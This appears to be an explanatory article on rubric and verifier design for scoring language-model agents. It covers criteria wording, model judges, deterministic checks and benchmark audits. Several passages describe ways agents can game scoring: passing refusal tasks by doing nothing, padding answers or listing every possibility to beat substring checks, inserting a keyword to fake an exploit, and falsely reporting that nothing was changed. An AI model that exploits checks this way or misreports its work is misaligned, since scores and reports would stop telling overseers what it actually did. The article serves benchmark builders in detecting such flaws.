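# Rubric design for scoring language-model agents across tasks and domains

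## How an agent's run becomes a score

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools. It might search a database, edit a file or run a program, then use the result to choose its next step. To compare agents, researchers and companies build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a method for deciding how well an agent did. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an evaluation as giving a system tasks, checking its answers or actions, and producing a score. It also points out that these scores influence which systems people build, adopt and trust. The scoring scheme is whatever turns the agent's work into a score.

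A run is one attempt at one task. It produces a trajectory, which is the ordered record of every message and tool call, and a final state, meaning the data and files as they stand when the agent stops. Task writers also write criteria, which are requirements that a marker can judge one at a time. A task's rubric is its criteria, together with any weights and the rule for combining them. Even a benchmark that runs a single test per task has a rubric, with one criterion. A verifier decides whether a run meets a criterion. Verifiers can be people, language models (called model judges), or deterministic checks, which are code that always returns the same verdict on the same input.

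### One booking, from instruction to average

Take an invented airline. Its policy document allows the agent to cancel a non-refundable booking only within 24 hours of purchase, or if the airline has called off the flight. Otherwise the agent must refuse, though it may offer to move the trip to another date for a fee. A customer, played by a second language model, bought a non-refundable ticket for $310 nineteen days ago and now wants the money back. The flight is on schedule, so the agent should refuse. The run goes like this:

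1. The customer asks the agent to cancel the booking and refund the fare.
2. The agent calls a lookup tool, which returns the fare type, the purchase date and the flight status.
3. The agent offers to cancel and asks for confirmation. The customer confirms.
4. The agent calls the cancellation tool. The booking changes from "active" to "cancelled" in the database, with a refund of $310.
5. The agent writes a friendly closing message, the customer thanks it, and the conversation ends.

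Suppose the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Verifier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The booking is still active at the end | Code that reads the database | Not met |
| The agent looked up the booking before giving an answer | Code that reads the tool calls | Met |
| The agent told the customer that the fare rules out a refund | Model judge that reads the conversation | Not met |
| The agent stayed courteous | Model judge that reads the conversation | Met |

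The run meets two of the four criteria, and its score depends on the combining rule. Under an all-or-nothing rule it scores 0. If the score is the share of criteria met, it scores 0.5, which seems generous for an agent that gave away $310 against policy. A designer who dislikes that result can make the first criterion a gate, which a run must pass to get any credit, and the score drops back to 0.

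Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so benchmarks often repeat each task. If $v_{ij}$ is the score of run $j$ on task $i$, with $k$ runs per task and $N$ tasks, the usual task score $s_i$ and benchmark average $S$ are plain means:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_{ij},\qquad S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

Suppose the agent refuses correctly in two further runs and meets every criterion in both. Under the all-or-nothing rule, its run scores are 0, 1 and 1, and the task score is 2/3. If the scores for the other 49 tasks of a 50-task benchmark add up to 31, the benchmark average is (31 + 0.667)/50, or 63.3%. A verifier that wrongly passed the forbidden cancellation would raise the average to 64.0%, so one mistaken verdict in 150 hardly matters. But if 10 of the 50 tasks call for a refusal and the agent wrongly cancels in half of those runs, a verifier that passes those cancellations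 adds 10 percentage points, and the error can't be detected from the average alone.

tau2-bench is a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer under written policies. In many tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) follows one airline run in which the agent made a cancellation that the policy forbade. The benchmark's own scoring failed the run because the final database didn't match the stored correct version. A model judge that read the transcript, which ended politely and smoothly, passed it. A short rule that compares whether the task called for a change to the data with whether a change took place classified the run as a "premature commitment".

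### What each verifier has to work with

Those three methods judged the same run on different evidence. The booking example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because each kind of evidence leaves something out.

| Evidence | What it contains in the booking run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | A cancelled booking and a $310 refund | Whether the agent checked the fare first, and what it told the customer |
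| Trajectory | The lookup, its result, the cancellation and all messages, in order | Whether the policy allowed the cancellation, unless the verifier also has the policy |
| Conversation alone | A courteous exchange about a refund | The fare type, if nobody mentions it, and proof that the cancellation went through |
| Delivered files | Nothing here; in another task, a report or a spreadsheet | The actions the agent took on the way to the file |

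A rubric can draw on several kinds of evidence at once. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) covers tasks whose criteria apply to both the files an agent delivers and its tool calls with side effects, which change something outside the conversation. For example, a refund letter is a delivered file and the refund itself is a side effect, and a good letter doesn't show that the refund was allowed.

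A judge given the trajectory can still see only part of it. In Im's main experiment, the judge received the transcript and the tool calls, but the software cut each tool result to 600 characters and trimmed any transcript longer than 12,000 characters to its beginning and end. If the fare type appeared at character 700 of a lookup result, the judge would not have seen it.

A verifier needs evidence about the run and something to compare it with. Im sorts evaluators by how much of the stored correct result, or gold annotation, they have. tau2-bench's own scoring has all of it, both the correct final state and a list of required actions. The short rule uses one item per task, which is whether the task calls for a change to the data. The plain model judge has neither the gold annotation nor the policy document, and a second version of the judge has the policy but no gold annotation. Deployed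 services usually have no gold annotation because nobody has worked out in advance how each customer's request should end. They therefore rely on model judges, so a benchmark score and a monitoring score for the same agent may be based on quite different information.

The agent's own account of its work deserves particular suspicion, because an agent could cancel a booking and then write that it had left everything unchanged. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, therefore bases its criteria on execution traces, the audit logs of the services the agent used and snapshots of the environment. It also stores the evidence for the verdict on each criterion, so a reader who doubts a score can trace it to a particular log entry or file.

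### Why a multiple-choice test is easier to mark

On a multiple-choice test, the model picks a letter and the marker compares it with an answer key. The question stays fixed while the model answers, and the answer can't change anything outside the test, such as a database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say agent tasks are harder to mark because their setup is complex and their outcomes lack structure.

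The setup includes an instruction, an environment and tools, and each can go wrong independently of the agent. A lookup service may hit its rate limit and stop responding. The database may still contain data from an earlier run. An outside website may change between evaluations, so that two agents face different tasks under the same name. The booking task also includes a simulated customer whose replies depend on what the agent writes, so two agents that start from the same request can be in different conversations by the third message.

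The outcome might be text, code, edits to files or a changed database, and many different outcomes can be correct. An agent that properly refuses the refund might leave the booking unchanged, or might move the trip to a later date after the customer accepts the fee. A check that accepts only an unchanged database would fail the second agent. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to include every state a successful run could reach, and to check parts of the state unrelated to the task as well as the related parts. Checks on text can also go wrong, since a program that searches the reply for "refundable" will match both "your fare is refundable" and "your fare is not refundable".

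Scoring methods have changed along with the tasks models are given. Earlier benchmarks compared a model's label with an answer key or measured how much its text overlapped with a reference text. Coding benchmarks then ran the model's program against unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Rubrics have become a popular way to define what counts as correct in open-ended work, where code can check only part of the result.

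### Reliability and validity

A verifier is reliable to the extent that it returns the same verdict each time it judges the same run, and valid to the extent that its verdict means what people take it to mean. Im applies this distinction, which comes from measurement theory, to agent evaluation. A judge that passes every courteous conversation will pass the forbidden cancellation every time, so it is reliable on this run but always wrong. A deterministic check is reliable by construction, so rerunning it provides no evidence about its validity. Unreliability does count against validity, though, because if a verifier passes a run once and fails it once, one of the verdicts is wrong.

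The verifier's reliability is separate from the agent's consistency. In the example, the agent cancelled in one run and refused in two. A good verifier should preserve that variation because it comes from the agent. To measure the verifier's reliability, one has to judge the same run repeatedly.

A verdict's validity depends on what the verdict is supposed to mean. Im separates three meanings of "success": the agent handled the customer's request correctly (by refusing it, if the request was illegitimate), it complied with the policy, and it changed the data when it should have and left them alone when it should not. These often occur together, but not always. An agent that rightly declines a refund after reading out another passenger's booking details has handled the request correctly and left the data alone, but it has broken policy under any sensible privacy rule. Im sensibly advises against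 naming an evaluator after the job one hopes it does. Giving a judge the policy document does not make it a measure of policy compliance until someone has compared its verdicts with an independent standard.

Zhu and colleagues divide the validity of an agent benchmark into two conditions, which form a chain from the agent's ability to the verdict:

$$\text{has the ability}\ \overset{\text{task validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow}\ \text{completes the task}\ \overset{\text{outcome validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow}\ \text{gets a pass}$$

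Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when a run gets a passing verdict if and only if it completed the task. Because each condition is an "if and only if", it can fail in two ways.

Outcome validity failed both when the agent that made the forbidden cancellation passed and when the agent that moved the trip to a later date, with the customer's consent, failed because the stored database had the old date. The verifier is at fault in both cases, and better code or a better judge could fix the errors without changing the task.

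Task validity fails when a task has a shortcut or is impossible even for a capable agent. If the lookup tool is down, an agent that understands fare rules perfectly still cannot learn which rule applies. If the only criterion is that the booking must still be active at the end, an agent can satisfy it by doing nothing, without even replying. Zhu and colleagues describe this flaw in τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, where an agent that returned empty responses could pass tasks such as changing a non-refundable ticket without being able to look anything up or interpret a ticket rule.

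They class that case as a failure of task validity, which is right if the task is only to leave the database unchanged. If the task is to refuse and explain, the silent agent has not completed it, so its pass is a failure of outcome validity. The classification therefore depends on a clear definition of task completion, which benchmarks do not always provide. The two conditions are also ideals, since a capable agent will sometimes make mistakes. For benchmarks that fall short of them, Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes guidance on interpreting and reporting the scores.

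### Four axes for describing a rubric

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) classifies agent rubrics on four axes: evaluation surface, verification mechanism, scoring semantics and criterion origin. The booking rubric's position on each axis is roughly as follows.

- **Evaluation surface** is the part of the run that a criterion concerns. The first criterion concerns the database and the fourth concerns the conversation.
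- **Verification mechanism** is the means of reaching a verdict, here either code or a model judge.
- **Scoring semantics** is what a verdict does to the score. "The booking is still active" could be worth a quarter of the credit, or it could be a gate.
- **Criterion origin** is where the requirement came from. The airline's policy is the origin of the refusal, while the demand for courtesy probably came from the benchmark's authors.

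Steunebrink presents the axes as independent. For example, a keyword search and a model judge can both examine the conversation, and either verdict can serve as a gate or as partial credit. Evaluations commonly mix mechanisms. In its engineering guide to agent evaluations, Anthropic describes how the team behind the Bolt AI agent grades its output with static analysis (a program that inspects code without running it), browser agents that try out the finished apps, and model judges that assess things like whether the agent followed instructions.

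The axes also help explain why two scores disagree. In Im's cancellation case, the benchmark's own scoring and the model judge differed in surface (database versus transcript), mechanism (code versus model), and access to the gold annotation, so that run cannot show which difference caused the disagreement. A cleaner comparison changes one thing at a time, as Im does by adding the policy document to the judge's prompt while keeping the model and the rest of the setup fixed.

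Where a rubric's criteria come from is perhaps the easiest axis to overlook, because a finished rubric rarely records it. Steunebrink argues that domain experts should write or at least specify the tasks. But according to Anthropic's guide, two engineers can read the same specification and still disagree about how an agent should handle edge cases. The airline's policy, for example, allows but does not require the agent to offer a new travel date, so one author might add the offer as a fifth criterion and another might leave it out. An agent that refuses politely, explains the fare and stops there would score 4/5 on the first author's rubric and 4/4 on the second's.

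## Writing the criteria and checking that they work

A loosely worded criterion can lead two judges to opposite verdicts on the same run, even when authors agree on what the rubric should require. Better wording removes much of this disagreement, so most guidance on rubrics starts there.

### From a requirement to a criterion

Suppose the author of the booking rubric writes, "The agent explained the refund decision clearly and helpfully." The agent tells the customer, "I'm so sorry, but I can't do that for you today." One judge passes this because it is plain and kind. Another fails it because the customer never learns the reason. Both readings are fair, so the author has to settle the question in the criterion itself:

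1. Find the source of the requirement. The policy requires a refusal, and a customer can reasonably expect a reason. Nothing in the policy explains "helpfully", so the author must define it or drop it.
2. Say what the judge should look for and where. Here it is a statement in the agent's messages.
3. Supply the facts, so that the judge doesn't have to look up the 24-hour rule.
4. State what else counts, such as a rounded figure or a different valid action.
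5. Split off anything that could be true while the rest is false.
6. Ask two people to judge the same few runs separately, and rewrite any criterion on which they disagree.

The vague sentence might become three criteria:

- The agent tells the customer that the airline will not refund the $310 fare.
- The agent tells the customer that the 24-hour period for cancelling this ticket has passed.
- If the agent offers a new travel date, it states the fee before the customer accepts.

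*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores research reports on everyday and professional questions, using rubrics that experts wrote under similar rules. The experts turn "about 100 words" into an accepted range of 80 to 120, and they prefer "distinguish monthly from annual billing" to "be accurate and detailed". *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) adds that no criterion should depend on another. Its model judge sees only one criterion and the response, not the task, so it could not apply a criterion that refers to "the option mentioned above".

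An agent that refuses without giving a reason or offering a new date now meets one of the two criteria that apply, and anyone reading the result can see what was missing. But an agent could now also meet both criteria with a message that contradicts itself, for example by refusing the refund, citing the 24-hour rule and then telling the customer to expect the money on Friday.

Splitting a criterion can also change the score of an unchanged answer. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested this on physician-written rubrics for medical conversations. They split criteria that bundled several requirements, divided the points equally among the parts, and had the same model grade the same answers again. If an answer meets one of the three requirements in a six-point criterion, splitting raises its credit from 0 to 2 when the criterion required all three, and lowers it from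 6 to 2 when the criterion required at least one. In the affected conversations, splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 percentage points, and splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered them by 8.2 to 15.9 points. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change.

Dixit and Hosseini advise rubric authors to write bundled requirements as separate items. That seems right when a criterion requires "all of" several things. But "at least one of" often introduces a list of acceptable alternatives, and an agent that picks one good option shouldn't lose points for leaving out the others. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the rubric author may have intended the original wording.

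### Holistic and analytic rubrics

In educational measurement, a marker with a holistic rubric applies all the criteria at once and gives one overall judgment, while a marker with an analytic rubric judges each criterion separately. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) takes these definitions from the education researcher Brookhart, who also distinguishes general rubrics from task-specific ones. Most agent rubrics are analytic and task-specific. Analytic marking gives more useful feedback than holistic marking but is slower.

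Analytic marking isn't always more accurate than holistic marking. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares model judges that assess an answer against a reference either as a whole or part by part. On the ASQA question dataset, whole-answer judging was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate for all four judges. On another dataset, judging the parts was at least as accurate. The experiment split the answers rather than the rubric, so it is only indirect evidence about how finely to divide criteria.

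Separate verdicts may also be less independent than they appear. In language tests, scores for different aspects of writing correlate strongly with each other and with the overall score, according to *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026). Some of this correlation is real, since people who write well in one respect tend to write well in others, but some may be a halo effect, in which the marker's overall impression influences every score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) try to reduce this effect in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, by sending each criterion to the judge in a separate call.

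Teachers also describe score levels, which helps when a yes-or-no criterion is too crude. The criterion about the reason for the refusal could have three levels:

| Level | What the agent tells the customer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reason, or a false one |
| 1 | That the fare rules prevent a refund, without saying which rule |
| 2 | That the 24-hour period for cancelling has passed |

Without such descriptions, a judge can interpret "2 out of 2 for explanation" in any way. Levels still leave room for error. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a model judge chose the reference level only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria, though it came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Coming within one level is less reassuring on a short scale, because a judge that always picks the middle of three levels is never more than one level out.

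### Four faults and their remedies

A rubric can be bad even if each of its criteria is clear. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe faults they found while building the Universal Verifier, a system that judges agents that click and type on websites. A language model writes the verifier's rubrics, one for each task.

Rubrics sometimes include "phantom" criteria, which score the agent on things the user never requested. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The early rubric also had criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, none of which the user had requested. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the phantom criteria, the same work earned 5 of 6 points and passed. The remedy is to tell the rubric writer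 to include only what the task requires. A writer who applies this too literally may leave out requirements that are real but unstated. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them.

A rubric can penalise one error several times. One agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the one with the longest surname. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. Suppose the list, the choice and the net worth are worth one point each. If the last criterion requires Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent loses two points for one mistake. Rosset and colleagues instead judge each step on the information the agent had at the time, so the agent loses only the point for the choice. This fairly measures how well the agent worked, but the user still gets the wrong person's net worth, so they separately judge whether the agent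 achieved the user's goal.

**Some criteria apply only under certain conditions.** For example, a user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight between Singapore and Langkawi, or to be told if no such flight was available. The rubric gave 9 points for searching and establishing whether there were direct flights, and 4 for reporting the seat price. If there were no direct flights, a perfect agent would score 9/13, or 69%. Marking the price criterion as conditional when writing the rubric fixes this. If there are no direct flights, the criterion is removed from both the points earned and the points available, and the perfect agent scores 9/9.

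**Rubrics written after seeing the run.** Early versions of the system wrote and applied the rubric in a single step. The model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent could satisfy, or criteria that matched what the agent had done. Now one step writes the rubric from the task alone, and a later step applies it. Unwanted side effects are an exception because nobody can list them all in advance, so a separate check looks for them after every run and can add a penalty. For example, an agent that only had to compare shipping options for a car part put the part in the shopping cart.

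Rosset and colleagues say that good rubric design alone accounted for roughly half of the gain in agreement with human labels. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 experiments. They call this evidence anecdotal. It comes from one expert's successive improvements, which can't cleanly separate the effect of each change.

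In a more controlled comparison, six other models graded runs first with their own rubrics and then with rubrics that GPT-5.2 had written. The switch changed kappa for the quality of the agent's work by between −0.03 and +0.09. So once the instructions for writing rubrics were good, it mattered less which model followed them. The comparison can't show how much the instructions contributed.

### Experts and models as rubric writers

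Expert rubrics take a lot of time to produce. LifeSearch has 203 tasks in Chinese and English and 4,014 criteria (19.8 per task), and it took more than 4,500 hours of human annotation, or about 22 hours per task. Roughly 40% of the criteria specify a number, an event or a named document. The experts revised their criteria over several rounds, then rechecked tasks with unusually low scores and tightened tasks that were too easy. The best agent's score of 63.4% therefore partly reflects how demanding the authors chose to make the benchmark.

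All this work made the criteria fairly clear. When two or three experts independently applied 402 of them to 20 reports, Wang and colleagues measured an average kappa of 0.715. The experts initially disagreed on 65 criteria, about one in six, but reached agreement through discussion.

Rubricon is a cheaper alternative that generates rubrics without human annotation. A language model writes five draft rubrics for a task. Another model then applies them to sample responses from one strong and one weak model, and the system calculates an "edge" for each criterion $c$:

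$$e(c)=\text{pass rate of the strong model}-\text{pass rate of the weak model}$$

If four of five strong responses and one of three weak responses pass a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge and adds criteria to it. Some come from the unused drafts and some from task requirements that the draft missed. For others, a model writes deliberately bad responses that might still score well, or a response that meets every criterion, and a reviewer looks for what is still wrong. Rubricon then removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could satisfy, and repeats the adding and removing once.

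To test the generated rubric, Tkachenko and colleagues used it to rank eight new responses per task, then ranked the same responses with an expert's rubric. Across four benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.428, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The first selected draft reached 0.364 and the best competing method 0.393. This is real progress, but the two kinds of rubric still often rank the responses differently. Knowing the correlation between two experts' rubrics for the same task would make the figure easier to interpret. Expert rubrics can also be flawed. The team dropped the chemistry tasks from one benchmark because of vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. Rubricon's tests cover only single responses in English, not runs in which an agent uses tools.

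Other evidence suggests that models mostly miss unstated requirements. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better response in each of 1,147 pairs. Judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they generated themselves. The pairs were deliberately hard, and the worse response was often longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary work. A poor rubric can even make a judge less accurate. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%.

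Expert material seems to help more when the type of work is less well known. In *FinProBench*, a benchmark of financial reports, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics that a model wrote from the task alone with rubrics that a model based on real documents by practitioners, and measured how many professional standards from other documents each rubric covered. For 30 occupations whose documents are common online, the task-only rubrics covered 89.2% of the standards and the document-based rubrics covered 90.7%. For 27 more specialised occupations, the figures were 78.0% and 99.1%. Models wrote both kinds of rubric, so the advantage came from the practitioners' documents. A reasonable approach is to let a model draft the criteria that anyone could infer from the task, and reserve experts' time for what nobody has written down.

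### Checking a rubric before use

FinProBench's rubrics have 38 to 49 criteria each. Every task comes with a reference deliverable, which is a real report by someone in the relevant job. Before using a rubric, Wang and colleagues put it through several checks, and a rubric that fails goes back for redrafting. Four of the checks matter most here:

| Check | What must be true | What can still go wrong |
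|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every explicit requirement in the task has at least one criterion | The rubric also has criteria that the task never called for |
| Alignment | An evaluator can check each criterion against the reference deliverable | Good work in a different form loses points |
| Discrimination | The rubric separates the reference from worse versions and identifies what is worse about them | The authors were wrong about which version was better |
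| Agreement | Two evaluators who score the same deliverable reach a kappa of at least 0.75 | Both evaluators make the same mistake |

In the agreement check, four model judges reached a kappa of 0.76 across the benchmark's 20 tasks, only just above the threshold, and no independent practitioners annotated the results. The check shows that models apply the criteria consistently, but not that financial professionals would accept those criteria.

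An old method from educational measurement can catch what the coverage check misses. In Lawshe's content validity ratio, each of $N$ experts says whether a criterion is essential. If $n$ of them say yes, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR}=\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}$$

If all five airline supervisors on a panel call the refusal essential, its ratio is 1. If only two call courtesy essential, its ratio is (2 − 2.5)/2.5 = −0.2, and the rubric's author should reconsider it. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied the ratio to 48 expert-written agent rubrics and found that 10 gave more weight to less essential criteria. A language model simulated their panel of five experts, so the finding is a reason to recheck those rubrics but doesn't prove them wrong.

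Models are so far poor at finding a rubric's faults just by reading it. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in 480 rubrics and mixed in 60 sound ones. A strong model gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for bundled criteria in the same medical rubrics, and the share they flagged ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%. Trying the rubric on real work is more informative, so the discrimination check is especially important.

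### Does the check build in the answer?

Researchers who use that check to revise a rubric until it ranks the human report above the model's can't then treat that rubric as evidence that humans do better. Wang and colleagues derive FinProBench's task rubrics partly from the reference report, and they concede that a human win under those rubrics is "close to tautological".

The bias also shows up in experiments. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that rubrics favored human-written text over model-written text by a larger margin when the rubric generator had seen the human version. Tkachenko and colleagues added criteria based on differences from an expert's answer and found that these criteria turned the expert's incidental choices into requirements.

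FinProBench's main comparison therefore uses a different rubric, based on other documents of the same type. Under this rubric, the human reports averaged 73.7 points and the three agents 70.3, 70.2 and 69.6. With 20 tasks, the confidence intervals overlap, so the result doesn't establish that the humans did better. The humans no longer have the advantage of having written the reference, but they may still benefit from sharing the profession's habits. They led on structure, compliance and presentation, while one of the agents led on depth of analysis. The rubric is fine for measuring whether a report meets professional conventions, but it may still favour the humans if the aim is to find the most insightful report.

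Rubricon has a subtler version of the problem, because it assumes that the stronger model should do better on every criterion. Suppose a user asks for a short answer, and all three weak responses are short but only two of the five strong ones are. The length criterion has an edge of 0.40 − 1.00 = −0.60, so Rubricon deletes it, and the finished rubric can't show that three of the strong responses were too long. The improved correlation with expert rubrics shows that the method does more than reproduce this assumption, but a rubric author should read the deleted criteria before accepting the rubric.

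Still, a rubric can fail the check. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. When practising attorneys compared pairs of answers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. When attorneys scored the answers with rubrics, the correlation was only 0.150. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, notes that the rubrics came from an existing benchmark, so nobody had tuned them to produce that order. The test may favour overall comparison, since the answers were built to differ in overall quality, but the rubrics missed differences that the attorneys could see.

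The objection is therefore decisive when the same ranking both shapes a rubric and serves as evidence for it. It has much less force when the expected order comes from somewhere else. An author can delete the risk section from a good report and check that the criterion on risk now fails, which doesn't require a view on whether humans or models write better reports. Authors can also set some ranked examples aside until the rubric is final, and leave out the agents they plan to compare. They can also ask people to rank the finished work without the rubric. In LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues had annotators rank anonymous reports from seven agents on 30 tasks. The annotators' order correlated at 0.89 with the order from the rubric scores. The top four agents were the same, and the bottom three changed places.

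## Deterministic checks and their two kinds of error

A deterministic check compares part of a run with something its author wrote down beforehand, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false pass accepts a run that did not complete the task, and a false failure rejects a run that did. Four methods cover most of the deterministic checks in agent benchmarks:

| Method | What the code compares | What the author must specify in advance |
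|---|---|---|
| String matching | The agent's answer and a stored answer | The accepted wordings and the required format |
| Final-state comparison | The data or files the agent leaves and a stored correct version | Every acceptable end state, and which parts of the data count |
| Unit tests | What the agent's code does on chosen inputs and what it should do | The inputs, the expected results and any names the tests rely on |
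| Fuzz tests | The outputs of the agent's code and of a reference program on random inputs | The reference program, the range of inputs and how closely the outputs must agree |

All four require the author to predict what agents will do. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues audited how well benchmark builders had managed this. From benchmarks that leading AI companies report or that had won academic awards, they chose ten open-source ones covering different abilities and scoring methods. They gave each benchmark one point per checklist item satisfied, then ran experiments to measure how much the flaws changed scores. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Because the ten were popular benchmarks rather than a random sample, these counts don't show how common such flaws are in agent benchmarks generally.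 The counts also describe the mid-2025 versions, and maintainers have since changed several of the benchmarks.

### String matching

Whole-string matching passes an answer only if it is identical to the stored one, so it tends to produce false failures. Substring matching passes any answer that contains the stored text, so it tends to produce false passes.

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, has had both kinds of error. One task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that failed because it replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the rule accepted only the park's name. Where WebArena used substring matching, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pad its answer with irrelevant material and still pass. This flaw and a model judge that accepted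 empty replies on some tasks together inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

An agent can exploit substring matching by listing every possible answer. Tau-bench scored 2% of its airline tasks by searching the agent's reply for certain text from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database would have passed them.

Task writers can reduce false failures by stating the required format in the task ("reply with the name of the park only"), so that a reply in another format is a real mistake. They can reduce false passes by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess or list. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points to WebArena Verified, a later version of WebArena that keeps only tasks its builders have validated.

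### Final-state comparison

To score a run, tau-bench resets its database, carries out the stored correct actions and compares the result with the database the agent left. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains that the comparison uses a hash, a short code that is calculated from the data and changes if any of the data change. This makes the check strict. If the agent in the booking example rightly refuses the refund but adds the note "customer told about fare rules" to the booking, and the stored actions add no note, the hashes differ and the run fails.

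The same check is far too lenient when the correct final state is also the starting state. The silent agent described earlier could therefore pass tau-bench tasks that called for a refusal. In the version Zhu and colleagues audited, these made up 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that did nothing thus scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Adding a criterion that the agent must tell the customer it can't make the change would fix this flaw. Benchmark builders can also publish the do-nothing agent's score next to the others, as Zhu and colleagues' checklist recommends.

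Since then, maintainers have mostly corrected the stored answers. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) lists 24 of the 50 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)* as having known faults in their grading or specification. Some of the faulty answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy barred it from cancelling. HAL also offers *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the other 26 tasks. The successor project, *tau2-bench*, reports more than 75 task fixes, including the removal of wrong expected actions and impossible constraints. Even with correct answer keys, an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. In the version of tau-bench that HAL runs, an untouched database still passes every task whose reference solution only reads data.

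A state can also be weak evidence of the event it is meant to show. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes the database pause and infers information from the delay. The check searched the database log for the SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, without causing a pause. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to fix this check and another that agents could pass through a shortcut in the network.

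False failures often appear when something a check depends on changes after the benchmark's release. OSWorld tests agents on desktop software, and some of its checks look for specific elements on live web pages. By the time of the audit, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, and one leading agent scored 28 points too low there.

One of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asked the agent to speed up a slow database query, but the verifier also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention. Buchanan and colleagues kept the check and added the restriction to the instructions. They repaired 28 tasks in all, and some agents' scores rose by more than 10 points.

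### Unit tests

Code that solves a problem can look quite different from the reference solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches (sets of changes to a program), 45 of which differed from the developers' code. Coding benchmarks therefore run the agent's program rather than compare its code with the reference solution.

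In SWE-bench, an agent has to write a patch for a reported problem in an open-source Python project. The patch must pass two groups of hidden tests. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Those in the second group, called regression tests, pass on the original code and should still pass after the patch. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers screened in 2024.

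The tests mostly come from the projects themselves, where developers wrote them to check one particular change. Other patches may be wrong in ways those developers had no reason to test for. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, built a system that looks for such gaps:

1. A language model writes tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then rewrites any test that depends on incidental details of the reference patch.
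2. A model writes "mutants", which are plausible but subtly different versions of the fix.
3. Three models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the reference patch.
4. If a wrong mutant passes, the system adds a test to catch it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the system loosens the test responsible.

One task is to change how the Django web framework passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, and the reference patch converts it to text. The original tests used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches failed a new test that used other types of input.

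Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches with which the top 30 agents had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that, among the top 30 agents of September 2026, the strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2%. For an agent that passed 400 of the 500 tasks, losing 17.7% of those patches would lower the score from 80% to about 66%.

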